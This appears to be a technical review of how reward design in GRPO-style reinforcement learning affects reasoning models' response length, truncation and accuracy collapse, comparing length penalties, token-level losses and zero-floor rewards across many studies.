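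Wang tried a similar filter on the household agents, dropping groups in which every attempt failed. The filter prevented the collapse, but success ended at 39.6%, about 10 points below ordinary training. Wang attributes the shortfall both to lost data and to leftover pressure in the mixed groups. The filter removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, but the experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

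### A second cause of long outputs

Training can also lengthen wrong answers when the reward table has no gap. The cause is the division by response length mentioned earlier for the Phi-4 run. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so training discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces short ones most per token.

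Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, make the argument first for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in the response. A token's advantage adds up the later errors in those predictions, with each error counting for less the further ahead it lies, usually by a factor of 0.95 per token. If the predictions change slowly, the only large error comes at the last token, where the actual reward R′ above or below the prediction becomes known. Its influence fades so quickly that the sum over all tokens is about

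$$\frac{R'}{1 - 0.95} = 20R'$$

however long the response is. Averaged over T tokens, that is 20R′/T. With R′ = −0.5, the average is −0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, because the longer response earns no extra reward. The effect comes from the way the algorithm converts reward into a loss.

To test the idea, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed to solve. Every response earned the same reward of −0.5, so a longer response could not score better. Responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did.

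The experiment is useful because its constant reward rules out a score gap. But Fatemi and colleagues overstate the result when they call the correlation direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth in response length. Under their formula, the loss falls whenever responses lengthen, whatever the cause. A comparison run with a different way of averaging would have settled the question, and the experiment covered only four problems and one small model.

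The same problems gave the opposite result under GRPO, where wrong answers scored 0. Rewards were equal within every group, so all advantages were zero, and the outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the remaining term in the loss, which penalises drift from the original model, was lower for short responses. Dilution in GRPO therefore requires some correct answers in the group, because otherwise the wrong answers have no negative advantage to dilute.

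Other experiments support the general pattern. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that, with a simpler fine-tuning method, a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct responses alone. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems that the model could sometimes solve, with average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. Under both algorithms, responses became shorter as accuracy rose.

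### Giving every token the same weight

*DAPO* corrects the dilution with a token-level loss, which sums the loss over all the tokens in a group and divides once by their total number. Each token of a wrong answer then gets the same weight, whether the answer has 2,000 tokens or 20,000. The paper reports that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original averaging failed to suppress. The change raised the AIME score only from 41% to 42%, but the developers say it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

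Liu and colleagues instead divide by a constant, such as the token limit. They found the length averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, so the problem is not confined to GRPO. In their comparison, a correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. Responses kept getting longer under standard GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but not under the corrected version, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on test problems. Because the corrected version also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

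Fatemi and colleagues think this diagnosis misses something, because a longer response has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. They attribute the pressure to the end-of-sequence token, since a negative advantage makes the model less likely to stop at that point. But a negative advantage also makes every earlier token less likely, and at each of those the model continued instead of stopping. In *CLIFF*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) count both effects under a token-level loss. The net pressure on length is the sum, over the group, of each rollout's advantage times its length. With rewards of 1 and 0, this sum is positive only when the correct answers are longer on average than the wrong ones. Wrong answers are usually longer, so a token-level loss should normally shorten responses. In measurements by Fatemi and colleagues, for example, one small reasoning model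 averaged 3,518 tokens on correct answers to a mathematics test and 11,519 on wrong ones.

That conclusion depends on truncated rollouts having negative advantages, which Han and colleagues note is almost always the case when they score 0 and nothing scores less. If wrong answers score −1, the correction can encourage truncation instead. If the six wrong answers in the first group have 4,000 tokens each and the two truncated rollouts have 20,000 each, the truncated rollouts count for a quarter of the group under the original averaging, but for 40,000 of its 64,000 tokens under a token-level loss. The push towards each truncated token becomes 2.5 times as strong, while the push against each token of the wrong answers is halved. A developer who adopts the token-level loss to stop rambling, but leaves the score gap in place, may therefore increase it.

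### Telling the two causes apart

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO when response length creeps up and accuracy does not. A score gap produces the same symptom, however, and that version leaves the sign of every advantage unchanged. More specific checks are available, assuming GRPO with its original averaging:

| Check | If a score gap is the cause | If dilution is the cause |
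|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of truncated rollouts | Positive | Negative |
| Groups with no correct answer | They reinforce truncation | They have no effect |
| Finished wrong answers | They become rarer | They become longer |
| Giving unfinished answers the same score as wrong ones | Growth stops | Growth continues |
| Switching to a token-level loss | Growth speeds up | Growth slows |

The first check is the easiest, since a developer can calculate it from saved rewards without another run. It should cover hard problems separately, because easy ones can pull the overall average advantage of truncated rollouts below zero even while training reinforces truncation on the hard ones. It must also use the advantages that enter the update, because masking removes truncated rollouts from the update.

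A positive average shows that the pressure exists, but not that it caused the growth in length. The last two rows are a better test of that, because the token-level loss should have opposite effects under the two causes. Four short runs would cover every combination of score gap, present or absent, and kind of averaging. If length grew equally in all four, neither cause would explain it, and the model might be reasoning longer because that solves more problems. Both causes could also operate at once, as they may have in the Phi-4 run.

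## Length penalties that push models to stop too early

Long outputs take more time and money to generate, so many developers subtract reward for length. Some penalize every token, and others penalize only length beyond a threshold or the group's average. DAPO's soft overlong punishment, for example, begins only near the token limit. A model can reduce the penalty by dropping redundant checks, but it can also do so by stopping before it has solved the problem, so length penalties can also lead to unfinished answers.

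### What a charge does to the completion threshold

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the developer subtracts 0.3 × ℓ/L from every finished answer, where ℓ is its length and L is the token limit. With a limit of 8,192, an answer of 6,144 tokens loses 0.225, so it scores 0.775 if correct and −0.225 if wrong. If an output without an answer scores 0, finishing has the higher expected reward only when the probability p that the answer is correct is above 0.225. In general, this threshold equals the length penalty. The penalty makes a wrong answer score lower than an unfinished one, even though the correctness reward is never negative.

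On a problem that the model has almost no chance of solving, the best-scoring output depends on what the charge covers:

| What the charge covers | Best-scoring output on a hopeless problem |
|---|---|
| Finished answers only, with a flat 0 for unfinished ones | Any output without an answer, short or long |
| Every output | A very short one |
| Correct answers only | None, since wrong and unfinished answers all score 0 |

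When a length penalty applies to every output, a short guess scores better on average than no answer. A model that has written 50 tokens can stop there or use perhaps ten more to box a guess, which adds 0.0004 to the penalty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a blind guess is right about once in a thousand times, and the expected reward is larger than the added penalty. Giving no answer becomes the better choice only if unfinished answers are exempt from the penalty.

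### The Kimi k1.5 length reward

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains a well-known length reward. It places each rollout's length on a scale from the shortest in the group to the longest and, as Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, describe it, gives positive scores below the midpoint and negative ones above it. For rollout i, the formula is

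$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives b_i. A wrong answer receives b_i or 0, whichever is lower, so it can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short. Adding this to a correctness reward of 1 or 0, with equal weight, gives:

| Length within the group | Correct | Wrong | Threshold if unfinished answers score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
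| Shortest | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-quarters of the way up | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1/4 |
| Longest | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1/2 |

Every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and the longest wrong answer scores lowest. If the same rule covers unfinished answers, a truncated rollout is the longest in its group and gets −0.5. An output that stops early without an answer gets 0, the same as a short wrong answer, so leaving out the answer gains nothing in either case. If unfinished answers instead get a flat 0, they outscore every wrong answer in the longer half of the range.

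The scale also doesn't account for how much the lengths differ. A group whose outputs run from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens gets the same range of scores as one whose outputs run from 1,000 to 10,000.

### Charging wrong answers for length

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) compares several length penalties on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each run used GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 1,200 training steps. Only the reward differed between runs. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and averaged 5,553 tokens per response.

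With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was still 88.8% after 1,000 steps, and response length had fallen to 4,091 tokens. With 0.3 × ℓ/L subtracted from the reward for every answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% at step 400 to 68.0% at step 1,200, when responses averaged 561 tokens. The model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 30% to 0%.

Another set of runs gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. These runs also varied β, the weight of a separate length term for wrong answers.

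| β | First collapsing checkpoint | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | None | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | Step 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | Step 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | Step 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | Step 1,000 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that GRPO's normalisation makes continuous length penalties on wrong answers prone to collapse. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, longer wrong answers get slightly lower advantages, and this small effect accumulates over thousands of updates. In groups with no correct answer, only length separates the scores, so normalisation cancels out the size of the length penalty, as it did for the wrong-answer penalty.

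The cancellation is real, but the paper's claim that the advantages diverge to infinity is wrong. In its example of two wrong answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however close their lengths are. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. All-wrong groups are also uncommon except on hard problems. At 20% accuracy, they make up 2.8% of groups of 16.

The experiments don't isolate the cause either. As printed, the term for wrong answers is −β(1 − ℓ/L), which subtracts most from the *shortest* ones and should lengthen them, whereas the explanation depends on a penalty that grows with length. Runs with higher β collapsed later, which fits the printed formula better than the explanation, but with one run per setting this could be chance. All of these runs also included the brevity bonus for correct answers, which caused a collapse by itself in one of the two runs with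 β at 0.

The published baselines in the comparison have a similar problem. GRPO-LEAD, for example, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length and varies only the score of correct ones, yet it fell to 55.8% accuracy. The uniform penalty of 0.3 × ℓ/L is the clearest case where penalizing long wrong answers ended in collapse, but it penalized correct answers too.

### Charging only correct answers

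Dai and colleagues observed a collapse in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with a penalty that appears to apply only to correct answers. Wrong answers score 0. A correct answer scores

$$1 - 0.2\,\sigma(z)$$

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average correct answer in the group, and σ is a function that squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. Correct answers thus score between 0.8 and 1. Since no wrong answer scores below 0, the completion threshold is 0 and there is no gap for an unfinished answer to exploit.

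| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy on five tests | 2024 AIME | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.9% | 74.1% | 100% |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 71.9% | 55% |
| Length penalty, after more training | 68.5% | 32.1% | 10% |
| GRPO-λ, same number of steps as the row above | 83.4% | 74.4% | 53% |

Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. GRPO-λ, the proposed correction, applies the length penalty only to the 20% of groups in each batch with the highest share of correct answers. Here λ is that fraction, not the wrong-answer penalty. In the remaining groups, correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0.

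Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, proves that a penalty of this kind can turn training against correct answers. The report covers Metis-1.6, a pair of language models that Vollmer built alone. For the larger, called Logos, he used a reward that gave a correct answer 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers scored 0. If a share p of the group is correct, half of those answers score 1 and half 0.5, so the group mean is 0.75p. A long correct answer scores below the mean when

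$$0.5 < 0.75p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

In a group of 16, that takes 11 correct answers. With 12 correct answers, the mean reward is 0.5625, and training makes six of them less likely because they are longer than the other six.

A smaller gap between the scores of short and long correct answers raises this threshold, which is 8/9 for scores of 1 and 0.8. But if the whole group is correct, the longer half always scores below the mean, and standard GRPO cancels out the size of the gap. Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes the pressure to be short from all-wrong groups but not from all-correct ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) makes a related objection to such rewards, that the zeros from wrong answers are included in the average used as the baseline for length.

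While training a version of Logos on mathematics and science, Vollmer saw a decline in accuracy that fits the proof. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 43.9% at step 40 to 34.3% at step 78. On 33 problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), it fell from 14 correct answers (42.4%) at step 50 to 8 (24.2%) at step 78. By then the average group was more than 56.7% correct, so many groups were presumably more than two-thirds correct. The timing makes the explanation plausible, but no comparison run tested it.

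It probably does not explain why the collapse began in Qwen3-8B. Dai and colleagues chose training problems that the model initially solved two to six times out of eight. With their smaller gap, a long correct answer scores below the group's mean only when about nine-tenths of the group's answers are correct, which should have been rare at first. They suggest that length fell faster than the model could adapt its reasoning, and note that easy training problems speed up the shortening.

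A model that learns to be brief on easy tasks can also become brief on hard ones. In an earlier stage of the Logos training, three-quarters of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks that need only a few hundred tokens, and none were science questions. The median response on GPQA Diamond shrank by a factor of 5.2, and accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.4%.

### Short answers and missing answers

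Average length doesn't show whether short outputs are concise solutions, hasty wrong guesses, or responses that stop without an answer. None of these studies reports how often models stopped without answering during a collapse, but accuracy sets an upper limit because every correct output must contain an answer. The collapsed Qwen3-8B still scored 94.6% on grade-school mathematics with an average of 250 tokens, so at most 5.4% of those outputs lacked an answer. It scored 32.1% on the 2024 AIME, so up to 67.9% of its outputs there could have lacked one.

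In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the reward included 1 point for a response with the right tags and a boxed answer. After the length penalty of 0.3 × ℓ/L, a wrong answer in the right format still scored at least 0.7, while an output without a box scored no more than 0. Boxing a wrong answer therefore scored higher than boxing none, so the models probably collapsed into short, wrong answers rather than missing ones.

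*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a length reward with exponential decay can cause "premature truncation" and unstable accuracy on difficult tasks. But the paper gives no count of truncated answers, and that reward had the highest average accuracy of the three compared. A forum post titled *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that two models trained on mathematics with a length penalty became more inclined to take shortcuts, which is a different failure from giving no answer.

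A length penalty can also reduce the number of unfinished answers. Before reinforcement learning, Logos hit a limit of about 64,000 tokens on 36% of the HMMT problems and solved 39.4%. At step 50, the mathematics and science version solved 42.4%, and its median length had fallen from 42,377 tokens to 7,964. Some of that gain may have come from reaching an answer before the limit.

To find out which of these is happening, a developer can separately count outputs that end on their own without an answer, outputs that hit the limit, and wrong answers among the rest.

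### How well the corrections work

Charging only correct answers closes the score gap, since wrong answers stay at 0 whatever their length. It is one form of the lazy length penalty from Yuan, Xie and colleagues, in *Shorten After You're Right*. Han, Huang and colleagues tested the choice directly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 100 steps of training:

| Length reward | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests | Average tokens |
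|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| None | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Restricting the length reward to correct answers was clearly better, but extending it to wrong ones did not cause a collapse. Outputs stayed long, and were longer than with no length reward. The paper attributes the worse result to short wrong answers and long correct ones receiving similar rewards, which made the training signal less clear. The problem may have been worse, because if the same formula applied to all answers, the shortest wrong answer in a group could score 1.29 and the longest correct one only 1.05. That should favour short wrong answers, so it is unclear why the outputs stayed long. The ablation is good evidence for applying the length reward only to correct answers, but it does not support the account of collapse in *Beyond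 Penalizing Mistakes*.

A drawback of limiting the length penalty to correct answers is that models have no reason to give up on hopeless problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) deliberately penalizes length in wrong answers so that models don't waste tokens on problems they cannot solve. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes length only in correct answers, but separately gives −1 to any output that exceeds the token limit. It adopted this rule after preliminary experiments in which about 10% of outputs were abnormally long and repetitive.

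Discounting multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with length. Wrong answers stay at 0, so this also closes the score gap. It discourages long reasoning on hard problems less than a length penalty on every answer does. Suppose that 4,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 10%. A penalty of 0.3 × ℓ/L, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, subtracts 0.146 for those tokens, more than the 0.08 they add to the expected reward, so the model does better to stop. If a discount instead halves the reward every 4,000 tokens, continuing is worth 0.05 and stopping is worth 0.02, so the model does better to continue. On an easier problem, where the same tokens would raise the chance from 70% to 90%, the model does better to continue under the penalty but stop under the discount.

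According to Dai and colleagues, S-GRPO uses such a discount. It interrupts one long response at several points, asks for an answer each time and gives later correct answers exponentially smaller rewards. But discounting does not prevent the inversion that Vollmer found. If four correct answers score 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their mean is 0.47, and training discourages the last two. Dai and colleagues list S-GRPO among the methods that lead to collapse, although their experiment tested only their own length penalty.

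Vollmer's remedy for the inversion is to raise any negative advantage of a correct answer to 0, as the proof requires. Training still makes short correct answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, but it does not push long correct answers either way. Three other versions of Logos, trained for coding, knowledge and agent tasks, used this change. The version that declined had already finished training, and Vollmer did not rerun it.

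Delaying the penalty until the model is accurate enough is meant to protect reasoning that is still developing. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the lazy penalty, which can switch off when accuracy in a batch drops, and ASRR, which doesn't penalize length until the model reaches a target accuracy. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the size of the penalty to the model's performance throughout training. It reports more than 50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy, without the collapse seen under a fixed penalty.

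GRPO-λ makes a similar choice for each group, and its accuracy was still stable at step 100, when its outputs were about as long as those at which the ordinary penalty had begun to fail. However, it ranks groups against each other, so it still penalizes a fifth of them even if accuracy is falling in every group. Selecting the most successful groups also concentrates the penalty where long correct answers are most likely to fall below the mean. *Just Enough Thinking* has the same problem because it penalizes extra tokens more heavily on prompts that the model usually solves. Delaying the penalty therefore protects hard problems, but easy ones still need something like Vollmer's change.

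ACOER, Lee and colleagues' method, combines a bonus for short correct answers with an automatic control on its size. The bonus starts at a weight of 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% whenever recent accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more. The method also measures length against a running average of correct answers instead of the fixed limit. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction, although accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. This was a single run, and the fixed bonus without these controls also avoided collapse in one of its two runs, so several more runs of ACOER are needed to show that the controls made the difference.

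## Stopping finished answers from scoring below zero

Closing the score gap doesn't require a separate rule for each penalty. A developer can add up all the terms of the reward and replace any negative total with 0:

$$r = \max(0,\ \text{correctness} + \text{format} + \text{other terms})$$

This lower bound is a zero floor. If unfinished answers score 0 as well, no finished answer can score less than an unfinished one.

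### The floor in a working reward

Clay and colleagues use such a floor in one of their rewards for the AIME problem 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, whose answer is 117. A second language model reads each rollout and gives credit for five steps: 0.05 for starting a valid algebraic method, 0.05 for finding how x and y are related, 0.10 for applying the limits of −100 and 100, 0.15 for counting the solutions on at least one line, and 0.25 for subtracting the duplicate (0, 0). A boxed 117 earns 1.0 in place of the credit for steps, and a boxed 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, earns 0.6. The reward then subtracts 0.3 if the rollout goes in circles without reaching 117 and 0.5 if it does not end with a boxed answer, and the floor is applied after these penalties.

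| Rollout | Credit | Penalties | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed 117 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Boxed 118 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Boxed 118 after going in circles | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Another number boxed, first three steps right, going in circles | 0.20 | −0.3 | −0.10 | 0 |
| A boxed guess with no steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated after the counts 51 and 67 | 0.35 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0 |
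| Truncated after all five steps, before the box | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Truncated in a loop with no steps | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Suppose the software gave every truncated rollout a score of 0 instead of applying this formula. Without the floor, the wrong answer in the fourth row would score −0.10, lower than a rollout that ran out of tokens. The floor raises the answer's score to 0, so the two are equal.

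The missing-box penalty in Clay and colleagues' original reward already prevents that problem. Boxing an answer never lowers the total, because it removes the 0.5 penalty and neither 117 nor 118 scores less than the steps that led to it. The floor mostly raises the scores of unfinished rollouts, because they have the lowest totals. The rollout truncated in a loop rises from −0.8 to 0, the same score as a boxed guess.

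Clay and colleagues made later steps worth more to discourage another way of stopping early. They warn that equal credit, such as 0.15 per step, could teach a model to complete three steps and halt with a "good enough" reward. They call the weights exponential, but they are the first five Fibonacci numbers times 0.05.

Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise raised this to 10.2%, and training with the detailed reward raised it to 92.2%. The two rewards differ in more than the floor, so the gain can't be attributed to the floor and probably comes from the credit for steps. A version first trained to avoid the right answer, 117, never produced it under either reward, but its average score under the detailed reward still climbed to about 0.6. An unboxed rollout can earn at most 0.10, so nearly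 all of its rollouts must have ended with a boxed wrong answer, which shows that partial credit can keep a model finishing its answers even on a problem it never solves.

### Why the floor has to cover the total

Flooring only the correctness term does not give the same guarantee. The next table combines a correctness term of 1 or −1 with a loop penalty of 0.3, and unfinished answers score a flat 0. The last column instead scores correctness as 1 or 0 and multiplies it by 1 minus the penalty.

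| Outcome | Plain sum | Floor on correctness only | Floor on the total | Multiplied by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with a loop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with a loop | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the floor applies only to the correctness term, a wrong answer that loops still scores less than an unfinished one. The length penalty of 0.3 × ℓ/L caused the same problem, even though the correctness term was never negative. This mistake is easy to make in software that sums several reward functions, because a floor inside one function does not affect the others.

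The penalties must also be small enough that every correct answer has a positive total. If they can add up to more than 1, the floor gives some correct answers the same score as wrong ones. In their film-quotation task, Clay and colleagues avoid this with a second floor. Extra text around the quotation lowers the reward, but never below 0.5, and an output without the quotation scores 0.

A wrong answer that scores 0 still becomes less likely whenever its group contains a correct one, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward after the floor is applied.

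### Multiplying by correctness

Multiplying the other terms by correctness also keeps the score from falling below zero, without clipping, as long as correctness is 1 or 0 and the other factor is never negative.

*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to train an 8-billion-parameter model that turns questions into database queries. A query that returns the right result scores 1 if the output has at most 512 tokens. Beyond that, the score falls in a straight line to 0.5 at the limit of 2,048 tokens, so a correct output of 1,280 tokens scores 0.75. All other outputs score 0, whatever their length. The trained model correctly answered 65.3% of the questions in BIRD, a test on realistic databases, using about 930 tokens per query.

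Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, multiply correctness by a length score that depends on the group. They take the median length b of the group's correct answers and give a correct answer of length n

$$\min\left(1,\ \cos\frac{\pi n}{2b} + 0.8\right) \quad \text{if } n < b$$

and 0 otherwise. They describe this as a smooth decay, but the score stays at 1 until n reaches 87% of the median, slips to 0.8 just below the median and then drops to 0. Correct answers at or above the median therefore score the same as wrong ones.

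This rule works worst on difficult problems. When a group has only one correct answer, that answer is its own median, so the printed formula scores it 0. Zheng and colleagues sample 10 rollouts per problem. If the model is right 10% of the time, 35% of groups contain no correct answer and another 39% contain exactly one, so the model learns nothing from about three-quarters of the groups.

Across five tests of mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, a 9-billion-parameter model's outputs still became 46% shorter while its accuracy barely changed, from 82.82% to 82.80%. A 122-billion-parameter model's outputs became 19% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 0.1 points. But Zheng and colleagues chose early checkpoints, typically around steps 16 to 20, because the smaller model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME dropped sharply after step 20. Multiplication stops wrong answers from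 earning anything for being short, but a model can still cut steps it needs.

An ablation added the length score to correctness instead of multiplying the two. Average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.8%, and outputs shortened by slightly less. Wrong answers scored 0 in both versions, so the ablation compares ways of scoring long correct answers and doesn't test the lower bound.

The choice between clipping and multiplying matters most for partial credit. Clipping the total at a floor keeps any positive credit for a wrong answer, as with the boxed 118. Multiplying removes that credit, including any bonus for boxing an answer, so a model that never solves a problem gains nothing by finishing.

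### What the tie costs

If wrong and unfinished answers both score 0, finishing has a higher expected reward whenever the model has any chance of being correct. On a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts, a finished answer averages 0.01, while one that runs out of tokens scores 0.

That is a weak preference, and it disappears when the model has no chance of scoring above 0. The floor also makes other penalties ineffective once the total reaches 0. A wrong answer that earns no credit scores 0 whether or not it loops, so training cannot distinguish a brief failure from a rambling one.

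The model learns nothing from a group without a correct answer unless the reward includes partial credit. With 16 rollouts per group, 44% of groups have no correct answer if each rollout has a 5% chance of being correct, and 85% have none if the chance is 1%. A tight token limit makes such groups more common, because it cuts off answers that would have been correct and they score zero.

### Training with wrong and overlong answers at zero

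In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement under a tight token limit. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. A correct answer within 4,000 tokens scored 1, while wrong and overlong answers scored 0. The larger model averaged 7,747 tokens on their tests before training, so the limit was about half its usual length.

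At the start of training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every rollout exceeded the length limit. Later, all 16 scored 1 on about 40% of the problems. With ordinary GRPO, outputs became shorter but accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept falling.

Liu and colleagues blame the training algorithm for this and changed it in three ways. First, they subtracted each group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Under GRPO, the only success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a success in a group that is half right. Dividing by a shared number reduces that ratio from 3.87 to 1.9, so a few rollouts that happened to fit under the limit get less weight. Accuracy then began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% above the GRPO run.

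The second change loosened the cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The cap had affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The third change was dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose scores are all 0 or all 1. Outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, without dynamic sampling, but with it they shortened quickly and then grew again as some attempts at harder problems began to succeed.

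| Model | Average accuracy on five tests | 2024 AIME | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 51.7% | 29.8% | 10,499 |
| 1.5B after | 56.7% | 34.4% | 2,466 |
| 7B before training | 68.0% | 55.4% | 7,747 |
| 7B after | 69.7% | 55.6% | 2,405 |

On the AIME problems, the larger model's wrong responses shortened most, from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131, while its correct ones went from 245 to 108. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to finish without any score below zero, even when the limit cuts off most of its early attempts. Dynamic sampling also made the missing signal from all-zero groups less of a problem than expected from the arithmetic. When answers score zero because of the limit, a model that learns to be brief on easier problems also starts to finish harder ones within the limit, though this would not help with problems it cannot solve at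 any length.

The recipe worked less well on a stronger 8-billion-parameter model. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, it cut the average length from 5,996 tokens to 2,735 but lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to public training problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by scaling down the largest quarter of the parameter changes and adding only those to the original model.

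In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an earlier form of the same reward. Their software discards everything past the token limit and grades the rest, so a correct answer boxed before the limit can still count even if the model goes on checking it. They lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model halved its response length but lost 3.2 points of accuracy.

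When Zheng and colleagues reproduced the method on a newer 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.6%. That model wrote about 23,000 tokens per answer before training, so these limits were far tighter for it. Methods often do worse when researchers with a rival method reproduce them, which may explain part of the drop, but a floor cannot make up for a limit that cuts off nearly every answer.

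*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* keeps the reward of 1 or 0 but drops the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Training then reduces to imitating the model's own correct, short answers and discarding wrong or overlong ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way kept its accuracy (59.9% against 59.0%) with about a fifth of the tokens. This result raises doubt about whether failures need to score below zero.

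### What negative scores are for

One reason is that wrong answers contain information. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) scored correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1, then trained one copy of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect ones. They trained on 7,500 competition problems, with 8 rollouts for each. They measured each copy's accuracy on a single attempt and the share of problems it solved at least once in up to 256 attempts, which shows how varied its solutions are.

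| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | 2025 AIME, 1 attempt | 2025 AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct ones weighted by 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

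The model trained only on its wrong answers nearly matched GRPO on single attempts, and its answers stayed as varied as before. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem, but the MATH results show the same pattern. This happens because making a sampled token less likely moves its probability to the alternatives, in proportion to how likely they already were. Reinforcing a correct answer instead takes probability away from all the alternatives, including other valid solutions.

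This supports learning from wrong answers, but not scoring them below unfinished ones. The experiment's reward had only two values, so an output with no answer presumably scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, and the model could not have earned more by failing to finish.

Models can also learn from wrong answers without a negative reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with wrong answers at 0 and masked the correct ones. Training on the wrong ones alone still recovered most of the gains on tasks where the model was already strong, because comparison with the group turns a 0 into a negative advantage. A zero floor does remove the negative signal from groups in which every answer failed. But on logic tasks where the model was weak, training only on correct answers consistently did better than training only on wrong ones, which suggests that the lost signal is not very useful.

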